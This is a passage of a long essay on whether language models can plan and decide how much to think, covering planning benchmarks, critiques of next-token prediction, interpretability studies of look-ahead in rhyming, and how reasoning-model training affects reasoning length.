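A long plan also goes out of date while she is carrying it out. Replanning after every small event would take up all her time, but an old plan wastes time too. Suppose that each replanning takes c hours, and that on any day the plan wastes a hours for every day since she last revised it. If she replans every T days, her average cost per day is

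c/T + aT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/a). With c = 2 and a = 0.04, she should replan every ten days. If her circumstances changed four times as fast, she should replan every five days. This assumes that things go wrong gradually. In practice trouble often arrives all at once, for example when the removal firm cancels, so a good planner would also watch for events that undermine the plan. To do that, it has to remember what the plan assumed.

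Memory generally matters more as a plan gets longer. If someone planning a house move remembers only that she chose removal firm A, she will have to compare all the firms again if it cancels. If she also remembers that firm B was nearly as cheap and firm C would not take the piano, she can ring B at once. A result is worth recording if the time to work it out again, multiplied by the chance of needing it, is more than the time to write it down and find it later. That chance is hard to estimate months ahead, and an AI agent with a limited context window faces the same difficulty when it decides what to put in its notes.

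Learning which thoughts were worth having is probably harder still, because the result of a long plan depends on hundreds of thoughts and a good deal of luck. Suppose that spending five minutes in the first week checking the end date of the old lease raises the chance of a smooth move from 60% to 70%. That is a large benefit, but if she learned only from how each move turned out, she would need about 180 moves with the check and 180 without it before the difference reached twice its standard error, which is roughly where statisticians start to take a difference seriously. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, but a person moves house far fewer than 360 times.

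Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One remedy is to reward a thought as soon as it improves the estimated result, without waiting for the real one, but this works only if the estimates are good. If the planner's estimates ignore lease dates, checking the date won't appear to improve the result. Larger steps also help, because the simplest learning methods pass information about a reward back only one step at a time. A reward at the end of 1,000 steps may take 1,000 runs through the task to affect the value of the first step. If the agent uses ten options of 100 steps each, it may need only ten runs.

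### Can language models make plans at all?

Researchers have tested planning in language models largely on formal problems, because a program can check the answers. They usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the types of object and the available actions, with each action's conditions and effects. Another lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In a delivery problem, for example, a truck and a package start in Paris, and the package has to get to London. One valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

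Valmeekam (2022) pointed out in *PlanBench* that most early claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or recalling its training text. PlanBench is a set of tests based on the kinds of problem used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The best models of the time fell well short on many of the tests, including the basic task of producing a plan. The problems were small. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, PlanBench used at most five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps.

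Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked with Valmeekam on this research, concluded that language models cannot plan. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) summarise the argument in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, the models are sophisticated pattern matchers that write fluently but cannot reason through a problem with many steps. His conclusion was supported by tests in which researchers replaced the names of all the actions and objects with random strings. This did not change the logic of the problems, but some early models then failed every task. Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed combining language models with separate programs that could make up for this weakness.

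This conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but results from newer models have made it outdated. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition. The tasks were far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked its plans. The researchers compared the models with three conventional planning programs, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

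| System | Normal names | Scrambled names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each task was attempted only once, so the gap of eleven between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best planning program is too small to rank them with confidence. The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is much too large to be chance. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning problems probably caused it.

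Someone who shares Kambhampati's view could reply that the newer models were just trained on more planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces offer some support for this, since the model regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure even when the names were scrambled. But in the other four domains, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with scrambled names, so recognising familiar problems cannot explain most of its success.

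The results also show that length alone does not make a plan hard to think about, because a simple procedure can generate a long plan. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps in a domain where a lift takes passengers to their floors. Any valid plan counted, so the lift could carry passengers one at a time, which takes about four actions each and requires no search. Even the largest task, with 470 passengers, needs fewer than 1,900 steps this way. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch.

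The models did worse on problems where simple recipes help less. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while the best planning program solved 22. In Rovers, where the planner has to coordinate vehicles that collect samples and take pictures on another planet, Gemini solved 16 tasks and the best planning program solved 34.

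### Why short plans can still go wrong

Some models fail at long plans that involve no real choice. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to keep pushing the box, but the model must give exactly the right number of moves. The test used 20 corridor lengths from 5 to 100, each in four orientations, and models had eight attempts at every map. The accuracy of GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B fell steeply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

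The main cause seems to have been miscounting, since a small chance of error at each square adds up over a long corridor. Having GPT-5-mini write the problem in PDDL for a conventional planner to solve helped only modestly, because the model often gave the planner the wrong corridor length. The test is fairly weak evidence of how well the models choose what to think about, since the corridor offers nothing to choose between. Monti and colleagues regard it mainly as a sanity check, and the three models they tested are well behind the best models of late 2026.

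In longer corridors, the models often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. This failure bears directly on managing mental activity, because a planner that detected it had already considered a position would have stopped or tried something else.

Scores can also fall over far fewer steps. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% with one step, 81% with two and 64% with three. GPT-4o scored 59% with two steps and 40% with three.

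Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, 2026) offer a possible explanation for such uneven results. They gave small open-weight models from three families 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. Some were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. Planning researchers call these facts landmarks. For example, having a signed lease is a landmark in a plan to rent a flat.

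The researchers then asked whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers, using a method from educational testing. A model with two abilities fitted better, and further abilities added little. In this model, the chance that system i answers question j correctly is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

Here θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂ are the system's two abilities, bⱼ₁ and bⱼ₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27, and perfecting the first ability would raise it only to 0.30.

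The first ability, which mostly concerns single steps, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, which mostly concerns what can be reached and what every plan must include, hardly improved. The researchers also ran the models in a harness with instructions to keep files of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers. For seven of the eight models that could use this harness properly, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

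This matters for long plans because judging an outline mostly means judging what is reachable. A planner that is good at single steps but poor at judging reachability will competently write out the details of an outline that cannot work. The largest models in the study had only 27 billion parameters, though, and the leading models may not have the same weakness. Corrêa and colleagues did not test reachability separately, but a system that often misjudged it would probably struggle to solve 245 of their tasks.

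### What the puzzles leave out

A formal planning problem lists every possible action, but the person moving house has to think of possible actions herself, such as asking the current tenant to leave a week early or lending the piano to a friend for a year. Russell calls this discovering actions. A standard PDDL task also states every relevant fact, so the planner never has to decide, as she does, whether to phone the landlord before thinking further.

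Some newer tests restore part of this. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on planning trips of several days and shopping for several products at once. The agents had to look for information the task did not give them, meet detailed requirements, and stay within overall limits on time or money. Even leading agents struggled. A shared budget also makes it risky to refine stages separately, since the best hotel for the first night may leave too little money for the last.

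Most of these tests penalize long reasoning little or not at all. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, a solved task counted the same however many tokens the model used. On some tasks with scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The planning programs in the comparison typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory just to run.

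## Why might better text prediction not be enough?

Like the planning tests run by Corrêa and colleagues, next-token prediction gives a model no reason to think briefly. This is one of five arguments for expecting, as Martin did in 2020, that better prediction would do little to improve how models manage their mental activity. Most of the people who made these arguments were thinking of planning in general, so some of the arguments apply more directly than others to choosing what to think about.

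### What the loss rewards

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 per token on a 10,000-token diary of someone moving house, and ten of those tokens decide her strategy (which flat she takes, whether she hires a firm or a van, when she gives notice). If the model halves its loss on those ten tokens, from 20 to 10, its total loss on the diary falls from 20,000 to 19,990, or by 0.05%. It could get practically the same reduction by predicting each of the other 9,990 tokens 0.05% better, perhaps by learning where she puts her commas. Two models with almost the same loss might therefore differ a good deal in how well they judge strategy.

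The arithmetic shows that the signal is weak, but training may still be able to use it. If ten tokens in every 10,000 are strategic, a training set of ten trillion tokens contains ten billion of them. Once a model predicts commas well, it has little left to gain from them, so further improvement has to come mostly from other tokens, including the strategic ones.

Once a writer states a strategic choice, the text that follows is much easier to predict, so much of the predictive benefit of understanding a plan comes from recognising it after the writer has chosen it. For example, a model that reads "we've decided on a van" in an account of a house move can predict the parking permit and the sore backs without being good at choosing between a van and a moving firm.

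The loss also includes no penalty for thinking, whereas the value of computation subtracts one. If a textbook solution runs to forty lines, training favours a model that writes forty lines, even where four would do. A model that answers without a reasoning trace can also hardly vary its effort, as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out in 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Such a model uses a constant amount of computation per token, so its effort depends on the length of the answer, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while people spend longer on harder problems.

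On LeCun's description, a model that writes more tokens gets more computation, which suggests a reply to him. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up a series of numbers and add them. When they had to answer directly, even very large models could not handle more than six numbers in one response, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100.

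Fixed computation per token also limits how much a network can work out at once, so training favours using its limited number of layers for whatever helps prediction most. This may well teach the network something about what to compute, but it doesn't teach it when to stop, because every token goes through the same number of layers even when the last few do nothing useful.

### What published text leaves out

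Writers mostly publish their conclusions. A blog post about moving house may explain why the family chose a particular removal firm, but it will probably leave out the evening they wasted thinking about curtains, and it can't list everything they were right not to think about.

A text can also present ideas in a different order from the one in which its writer worked them out. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of novels that open with a conflict, then supply the backstory that helps resolve it. The novelist has to work out the backstory before the conflict, but a model is trained to predict the conflict first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such novels would generate arbitrary conflicts and backstories and then contrived resolutions, though they admit that this is hard to test.

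This objection is mainly about the training text, and some text does record deliberation. Students post worked solutions, and people on repair forums describe the fixes they tried before one worked. Bachmann and Nagarajan point to theoretical results showing that a predictor can learn otherwise unlearnable multi-step problems if the text spells out each intermediate step before the answer. LeCun also observed in the interview that most people learn their plans from others rather than inventing them. A model trained on many accounts of house moves can suggest measuring the stairs, even if none of the writers explained how they thought of doing so. LeCun doubted that this would help in situations unlike any in the training text.

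Even a complete record of someone's thinking would be flawed training material, because it shows when stopping was worthwhile for that person. Someone hiring a removal firm may stop at three quotes because each one takes a phone call. A program that can collect 300 quotes in a minute should probably stop at a different point, which it won't learn by imitating that person.

### Correct answers that teach a shortcut

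Next-token training usually relies on teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small path-finding task to show how teacher forcing can fail when an early choice depends on something much later.

The task uses a map shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from the centre. Each arm is an unbranched line of points. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the connections between points. It has to write the points on the path from the centre to the goal. The points have random numbers as labels, so memorising old maps doesn't help. An easy method is to start at the goal, follow the connections back to the centre and write the result in reverse.

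Suppose the correct path is 12, 47, 8, 63, 20. Under teacher forcing, the model has already seen 12 and 47 when it has to predict 8, so it only needs to look up what comes after 47. It can predict 63 and 20 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup doesn't work for 47, because 12, the centre, connects to every arm.

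Once a model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later points and has to learn the whole method from the first step alone. This is very hard because a method with one faulty operation usually gives a wrong first step, just as a method with five does, so partial progress brings no reward. If each of five operations had ten candidates, the model might have to search through 10⁵ combinations with no sign that it was getting closer. In general, with C candidates for each of l operations, the search grows as Cˡ.

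The researchers trained several models on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training answers perfectly. One was GPT-2 large, which had already learned from ordinary text, and another used Mamba, an architecture quite different from the transformers behind most language models. On new maps of the same shape, the models found the correct path about as often as picking an arm at random would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

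Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, nearly all the models followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the training answers ran backwards, from the goal to the centre, even models trained from scratch learned the task. So the networks could represent a solution, and ordinary training could find it once reversing the answer removed the need to look ahead.

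Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the answer during training, so that the model had to predict every point on the path from the map alone. This was so hard on most maps that the models couldn't fit even the training examples, but it worked on some of the easier ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes this remedy as inconsistent but still counts it as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a training objective that makes the model look both forwards and backwards along the sequence is more reliable.

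This is good evidence that the training objective can prevent a network from learning to look ahead. It's less clear how much this matters for ordinary text, where the earlier words seldom reveal everything that follows. A reasoning trace might also remove the difficulty, because a model could write the path backwards in its trace and then copy it out in the right order. But the training text in the experiment contained no such working, so the model would have to learn to write it some other way.

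Choosing what to think about first is much like choosing the first step on the map. If the diary says "Before anything else, I checked when the lease ended", a model can easily predict that the next sentence will give a date. Knowing to check the lease first is harder, and the reason for checking it may only become clear weeks later.

### Do errors multiply?

LeCun's best-known argument concerns what happens after training. In a talk in March 2023 he showed a slide declaring autoregressive language models doomed, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that he repeated the claim in September 2025. "Autoregressive" is the technical term for writing one token at a time. If every step has the same chance e of a fatal error, the chance of a flawless run of n steps is

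P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct falls to half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to half after 693 steps, and a run of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes the chance of an error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview. The assumption about recovery probably matters most. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument in which later tokens can never bring a sequence closer to a correct one. That may suit a text in which every token counts, but not a reasoning trace,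 where only the final answer matters and a model can write a wrong line, detect the mistake and start again.

Miranda suggests an alternative in which the model can move between being on track and off track. If it goes wrong with probability e at each step on track, and recovers with probability r at each step off track, then over a long run it will be on track for a fraction

r/(e + r)

of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 91%, however long the run. With r = 0, it falls to zero, as LeCun's argument says. Miranda proposes measuring which pattern real systems follow when a program checks their work, but has not yet reported any results.

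The risk may also be very uneven. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small number of key tokens hold a long text together and that the rest are nearly always safe. If k of the n tokens are key, then

P ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose that only the ten strategic tokens in the 10,000-token diary carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry practically none. The chance of a flawless text is then about 90%, compared with about 1 in 10⁴⁴ if every token carried a 1% risk. This is a strong reply to LeCun, but it does little to ease the worry about the loss, because a flawless text now depends almost entirely on ten tokens that are only a thousandth of the tokens in the loss.

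Bachmann and Nagarajan also distinguish failing to carry out a plan from never having learned to make one. Errors that build up are failures to carry out a plan, and a program around the model could catch them and make it backtrack. But someone or something has to decide when to check for errors, just as a planner has to decide when to replan, so recovering well depends partly on managing mental activity well.

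### Small gains and long runs

Sinha and colleagues turn the same formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is approximately

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes its score on short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks with ten times as many steps at the same success rate. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly.

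To test how models perform over many steps, the researchers gave them a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts from training. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate thinking, even the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

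Part of the problem was that the models' accuracy at each step fell as the run went on. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more errors when the record contained more. Those with more than 200 billion parameters performed well with a long, correct record, but they too did worse when it contained errors.

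Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training causes this fault. A good predictor continues a text in the way the text is going, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with more wrong sums. If they are right, better prediction may make the fault worse.

Qwen3 reasoning models did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give correct answers rather than likely continuations. They may also have done better because they worked out each turn without their earlier reasoning in context. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, which gives the second explanation some support. Asking ordinary models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

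The researchers also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step was equally risky, GPT-5 made about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. That figure is compatible with LeCun's formula, but a model this accurate can complete thousands of steps before it is likely to fail. Like the Sokoban corridors, the task gave the models no choices to make, so it is weak evidence of how well they manage mental activity.

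### Plans inside a text predictor

There is also a case for expecting prediction to teach planning. People who plan wrote much of the training text, and it's easier to predict what someone will write next if you know what they are trying to do. By the chain rule of probability,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

so a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can represent any pattern of text at all. A perfect predictor of an expert planner's writing would write plans as good as hers, and would repeat her bad habits too. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but point out that it concerns what a network could represent, and training may never get there.

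Researchers can now look for plans directly by examining a model's activations, the numbers its network computes to produce the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its activations represented "rabbit" before it had written any of this line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* noted that this fits badly with the view that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete.

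Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found the examples persuasive but few, and outsiders could not repeat the work on a private model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. By changing the activations at the end of the first line, they could usually switch the second line to a different rhyme. In one case, this changed Gemma2 9B's output from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line already led towards it. This held for models trained only on prediction, though the effect was generally stronger after further training to follow instructions.

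Other researchers have found less planning, partly because they used a stricter standard. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" next, a model has to anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

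In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters by replacing the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, 63% of the time at the most effective layer. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word at the end of the first line, even though their activations at the line break also contained information about the coming rhyme. A model that can retrieve the rhyme from that word when needed may not need much of a plan. Maar and colleagues made most of their changes at the same word, which may explain why they found an effect in every model, although it doesn't explain the result of their missing-word test as easily.

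Models also seem to plan on some tasks and not others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B planned its answers to some programming problems and improvised others, with no clear pattern. The model sometimes planned towards a wrong answer. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could predict the token eight places ahead from a model's activations no better than by guessing from word frequencies.

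Prediction therefore does seem to teach models to look ahead, usually by a few words, when this helps them predict. Planning a house move requires looking much further ahead. The model is also planning what to write, without having to decide whether finding a better rhyme is worth more time.

Anthropic has also tested whether a model can direct its activations on request, which is closer to managing mental activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the experiments, which the company first published in October 2025. VentureBeat reported that in one of them, researchers told a model to "think about" a particular word while it wrote something unrelated, and looked for the effect on its activations. Models could strengthen or weaken a word's representation in response to instructions or incentives. Anthropic describes this as a degree of control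 over internal states, but warns that the models' introspective abilities are still highly unreliable and limited.

A model that can do this has one of the abilities it would need to manage its thinking. But the researchers chose the word, so the experiment didn't test whether the model can work out for itself what to think about. Someone moving house can think about her piano as soon as a friend mentions it, and still forget it if nobody does. The Claude models had also been trained on much more than prediction, so the result doesn't show whether prediction alone would have produced this control.

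### From predictor to agent

Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that a good text predictor might be fairly easy to retrain as an agent. LeCun partly agreed in the 2024 interview. He said that fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) could teach a language model to plan a trip from New York to Paris, at least down to the level that words can describe. He also expected that systems that plan their answers before giving them would appear within a few years, but thought their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. The reasoning models that followed still write one token at a time. Developers built them largely by changing the training, which suggests that writing one token at a time was less of an obstacle than he thought.

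None of the five arguments shows that a network trained to predict text can't also learn to control its effort. The path-finding models failed because of how the researchers trained them, and the errors in long sums became much less serious once models could think before answering. The lack of a penalty for thinking is a harder problem, because reducing the prediction loss, however far, doesn't add one. Prediction alone therefore doesn't train a model to decide how much thought a problem deserves. Developers can add a penalty afterwards, for example by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a little for every token the model uses. Researchers need to test whether a predictor can learn good judgement from that kind of training.

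## Do reasoning models choose well how long to think about one problem?

The first widely studied reasoning models were trained without a penalty for long reasoning, and their reasoning traces grew longer and longer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024 but kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The most informative model in that paper is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because it went straight from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions.

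Each step of its training went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, all with answers that a program could check.
2. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, each with a reasoning trace followed by an answer.
3. A program scored the attempts. It gave credit for a correct answer and for putting the trace and the answer in the required places, and it ignored what the trace contained.
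4. The training rule, called GRPO, compared each attempt with the others at the same question. It made the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Nobody taught the model to check its work, but if attempts that include a check succeed 50% of the time and the rest succeed 40% of the time, checks will be more common among the better-than-average attempts, so the rule makes the model check more often. Backtracking, where the model drops a line of thought and tries another, becomes more common in the same way. But the rule doesn't distinguish tokens that helped from those that didn't, so it also reinforces pointless remarks that happen to accompany right answers.

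R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew steadily to thousands of tokens, and it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while going back over its work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

DeepSeek limited this growth by capping attempts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps. When it then doubled the cap, both the length of the attempts and the scores jumped. Below the cap, a right answer earned the same reward after 300 tokens as after 30,000. With no penalty for length, any extra thinking that made a right answer even slightly more likely had a positive value of computation. Training this way encourages a model to learn how to use more time but gives it hardly any incentive to learn when to stop.

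### Where the habits came from

Some of these habits were there before the reinforcement learning began. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the text predictor that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero. The predictor already wrote things like "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" and "Let's check if we made an error". A likely reason, given in *DeepSeek-R1*, is that the predictor's training text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

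This bears on the disagreement of 2020. Training on prediction had taught the model to write like someone who monitors their own thinking, and perhaps gave it some of that skill. Reinforcement learning then made the model use both more, which is roughly what Kokotajlo meant by a predictor that might be easy to retrain. It's less clear that the self-monitoring phrases always have an effect. R1-Zero's output contained reflection more often than the predictor's did, but Liu and colleagues found that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

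### A rule that favoured long mistakes

DeepSeek took the growing traces as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from a flaw in GRPO. The rule divides the reward signal for an attempt by the attempt's length, so each token receives a push of

(R − m) / (s × L),

where R is the attempt's reward, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that question, and L is the attempt's length in tokens.

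Suppose that right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and half of the 16 attempts are right. Then m and s are both 0.5, and a wrong attempt gets a push of −1/L per token. That is −0.001 per token if the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.0001 if it is 10,000 tokens long. The rule therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short right answers more than long ones. On problems where nearly all the attempts are wrong, the overall effect is to favour length.

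Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by L and s. (Dividing by s causes a separate problem, since it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.) The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with each rule. Under both rules, the attempts got longer as the scores rose, but only GRPO kept lengthening them after the scores had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy.

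*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on wrong answers as well as right ones makes a model's outputs longer. The same flaw appears in versions of PPO, an older training rule. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source versions, and all five divided by length although PPO's formula doesn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends the remedy to developers whose models' answers grow longer without becoming more accurate.

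Liu and colleagues argue convincingly that the rule is biased, but they don't establish how much of R1-Zero's growth in length came from that bias. They tested the remedy on models hundreds of times smaller, and the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show the division by length, so the bias may have been weaker in DeepSeek's own training. Attempts also grew longer under the corrected rule while scores were rising, so some of the growth was probably useful. Even so, longer traces are poor evidence that a model is learning to manage its thinking.

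### Do they give harder problems more thought?

*DeepSeek-R1* makes a stronger claim, that the model matches its effort to the problem. DeepSeek tested this on R1, a more polished model than R1-Zero, using 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems, more than 18,000 on the hardest, and fewer than 100 when asked for 1 + 1. The training did not directly reward matching effort to difficulty, and DeepSeek suggests that the gap between easy and hard problems would widen if developers trained models explicitly to allocate tokens.

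The pattern is encouraging, but it would partly appear even in a model that didn't manage its thinking, because hard problems need more steps. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand writes more lines than when multiplying two one-digit numbers, without deciding to try harder.

Effort also shouldn't keep rising with difficulty. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and 5,000 more tokens cost $0.05. If those tokens would raise the chance of success from 98% to 99%, they are worth $0.01 and the model should stop. If they would raise it from 40% to 70%, they are worth $0.30 and the model should continue. If the problem is nearly hopeless and they would raise it from 0% to 1%, they are again worth $0.01 and the model should stop. A model that manages its effort well therefore uses few tokens on easy or hopeless problems and the most on problems at the edge of its ability. DeepSeek's graph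 can't show whether R1 gives up at the right point, because it counts the tokens R1 used to reach correct answers.

A better test is to check what the model used its tokens for. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) divided traces into rounds, each of which reaches an answer to the whole problem. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3, it solved the problem 13 times in one response. On mathematics tests, it usually produced two to four rounds, as did R1. The first round was right more than 90% of the time, so later rounds could seldom improve the answer.

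Both models also tended to produce more rounds on the easier tests. This is compatible with DeepSeek's figures because a round on an easy problem is short. A model can use fewer tokens on easy problems and still waste a larger share of them.

Researchers call this failure overthinking. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) notes that most of the early evidence came from mathematics, and it also tests simple questions in other subjects. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1 sometimes reasons too much about simple questions.

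On hard problems, the same models can fail in the opposite way. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang et al., 2025) examined how often QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 switched ideas, which the models often marked with the word "alternatively". Wrong responses were on average 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more switches. Hard problems might produce long, wandering traces anyway, so these figures alone don't show that switching caused the errors. But over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one idea that could have led to the right answer. When the researchers made the words that signal a switch less likely, without retraining the model, accuracy improved on several difficult tests, which is decent evidence that the models were dropping good ideas too soon.

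Wang and colleagues call this underthinking, even though the responses were long. The models had plenty of tokens but used them on the wrong things, so simply limiting the length of their responses would not have helped.

The two failures pull in opposite directions, so a developer can hide one by making the other worse. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tries to prevent this by combining two scores. The first, A, is accuracy on easy questions, with a deduction for thinking tokens. The second, B, is accuracy on problems that reward longer thought. The overall score is

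2AB / (A + B),

which is high only if both parts are. Claude Sonnet 4 with its thinking turned off scored 97.4 on the easy questions but 32.1 on the hard ones, for a total of 48.3. GPT-4o got 17.8. Thinking did not guarantee a better total. Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, scored 11.2, below the 16.6 of Mistral's similar-sized model that doesn't reason before answering. The benchmark found no model that did as well as possible on both halves.

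### Can more thought make the answer worse?

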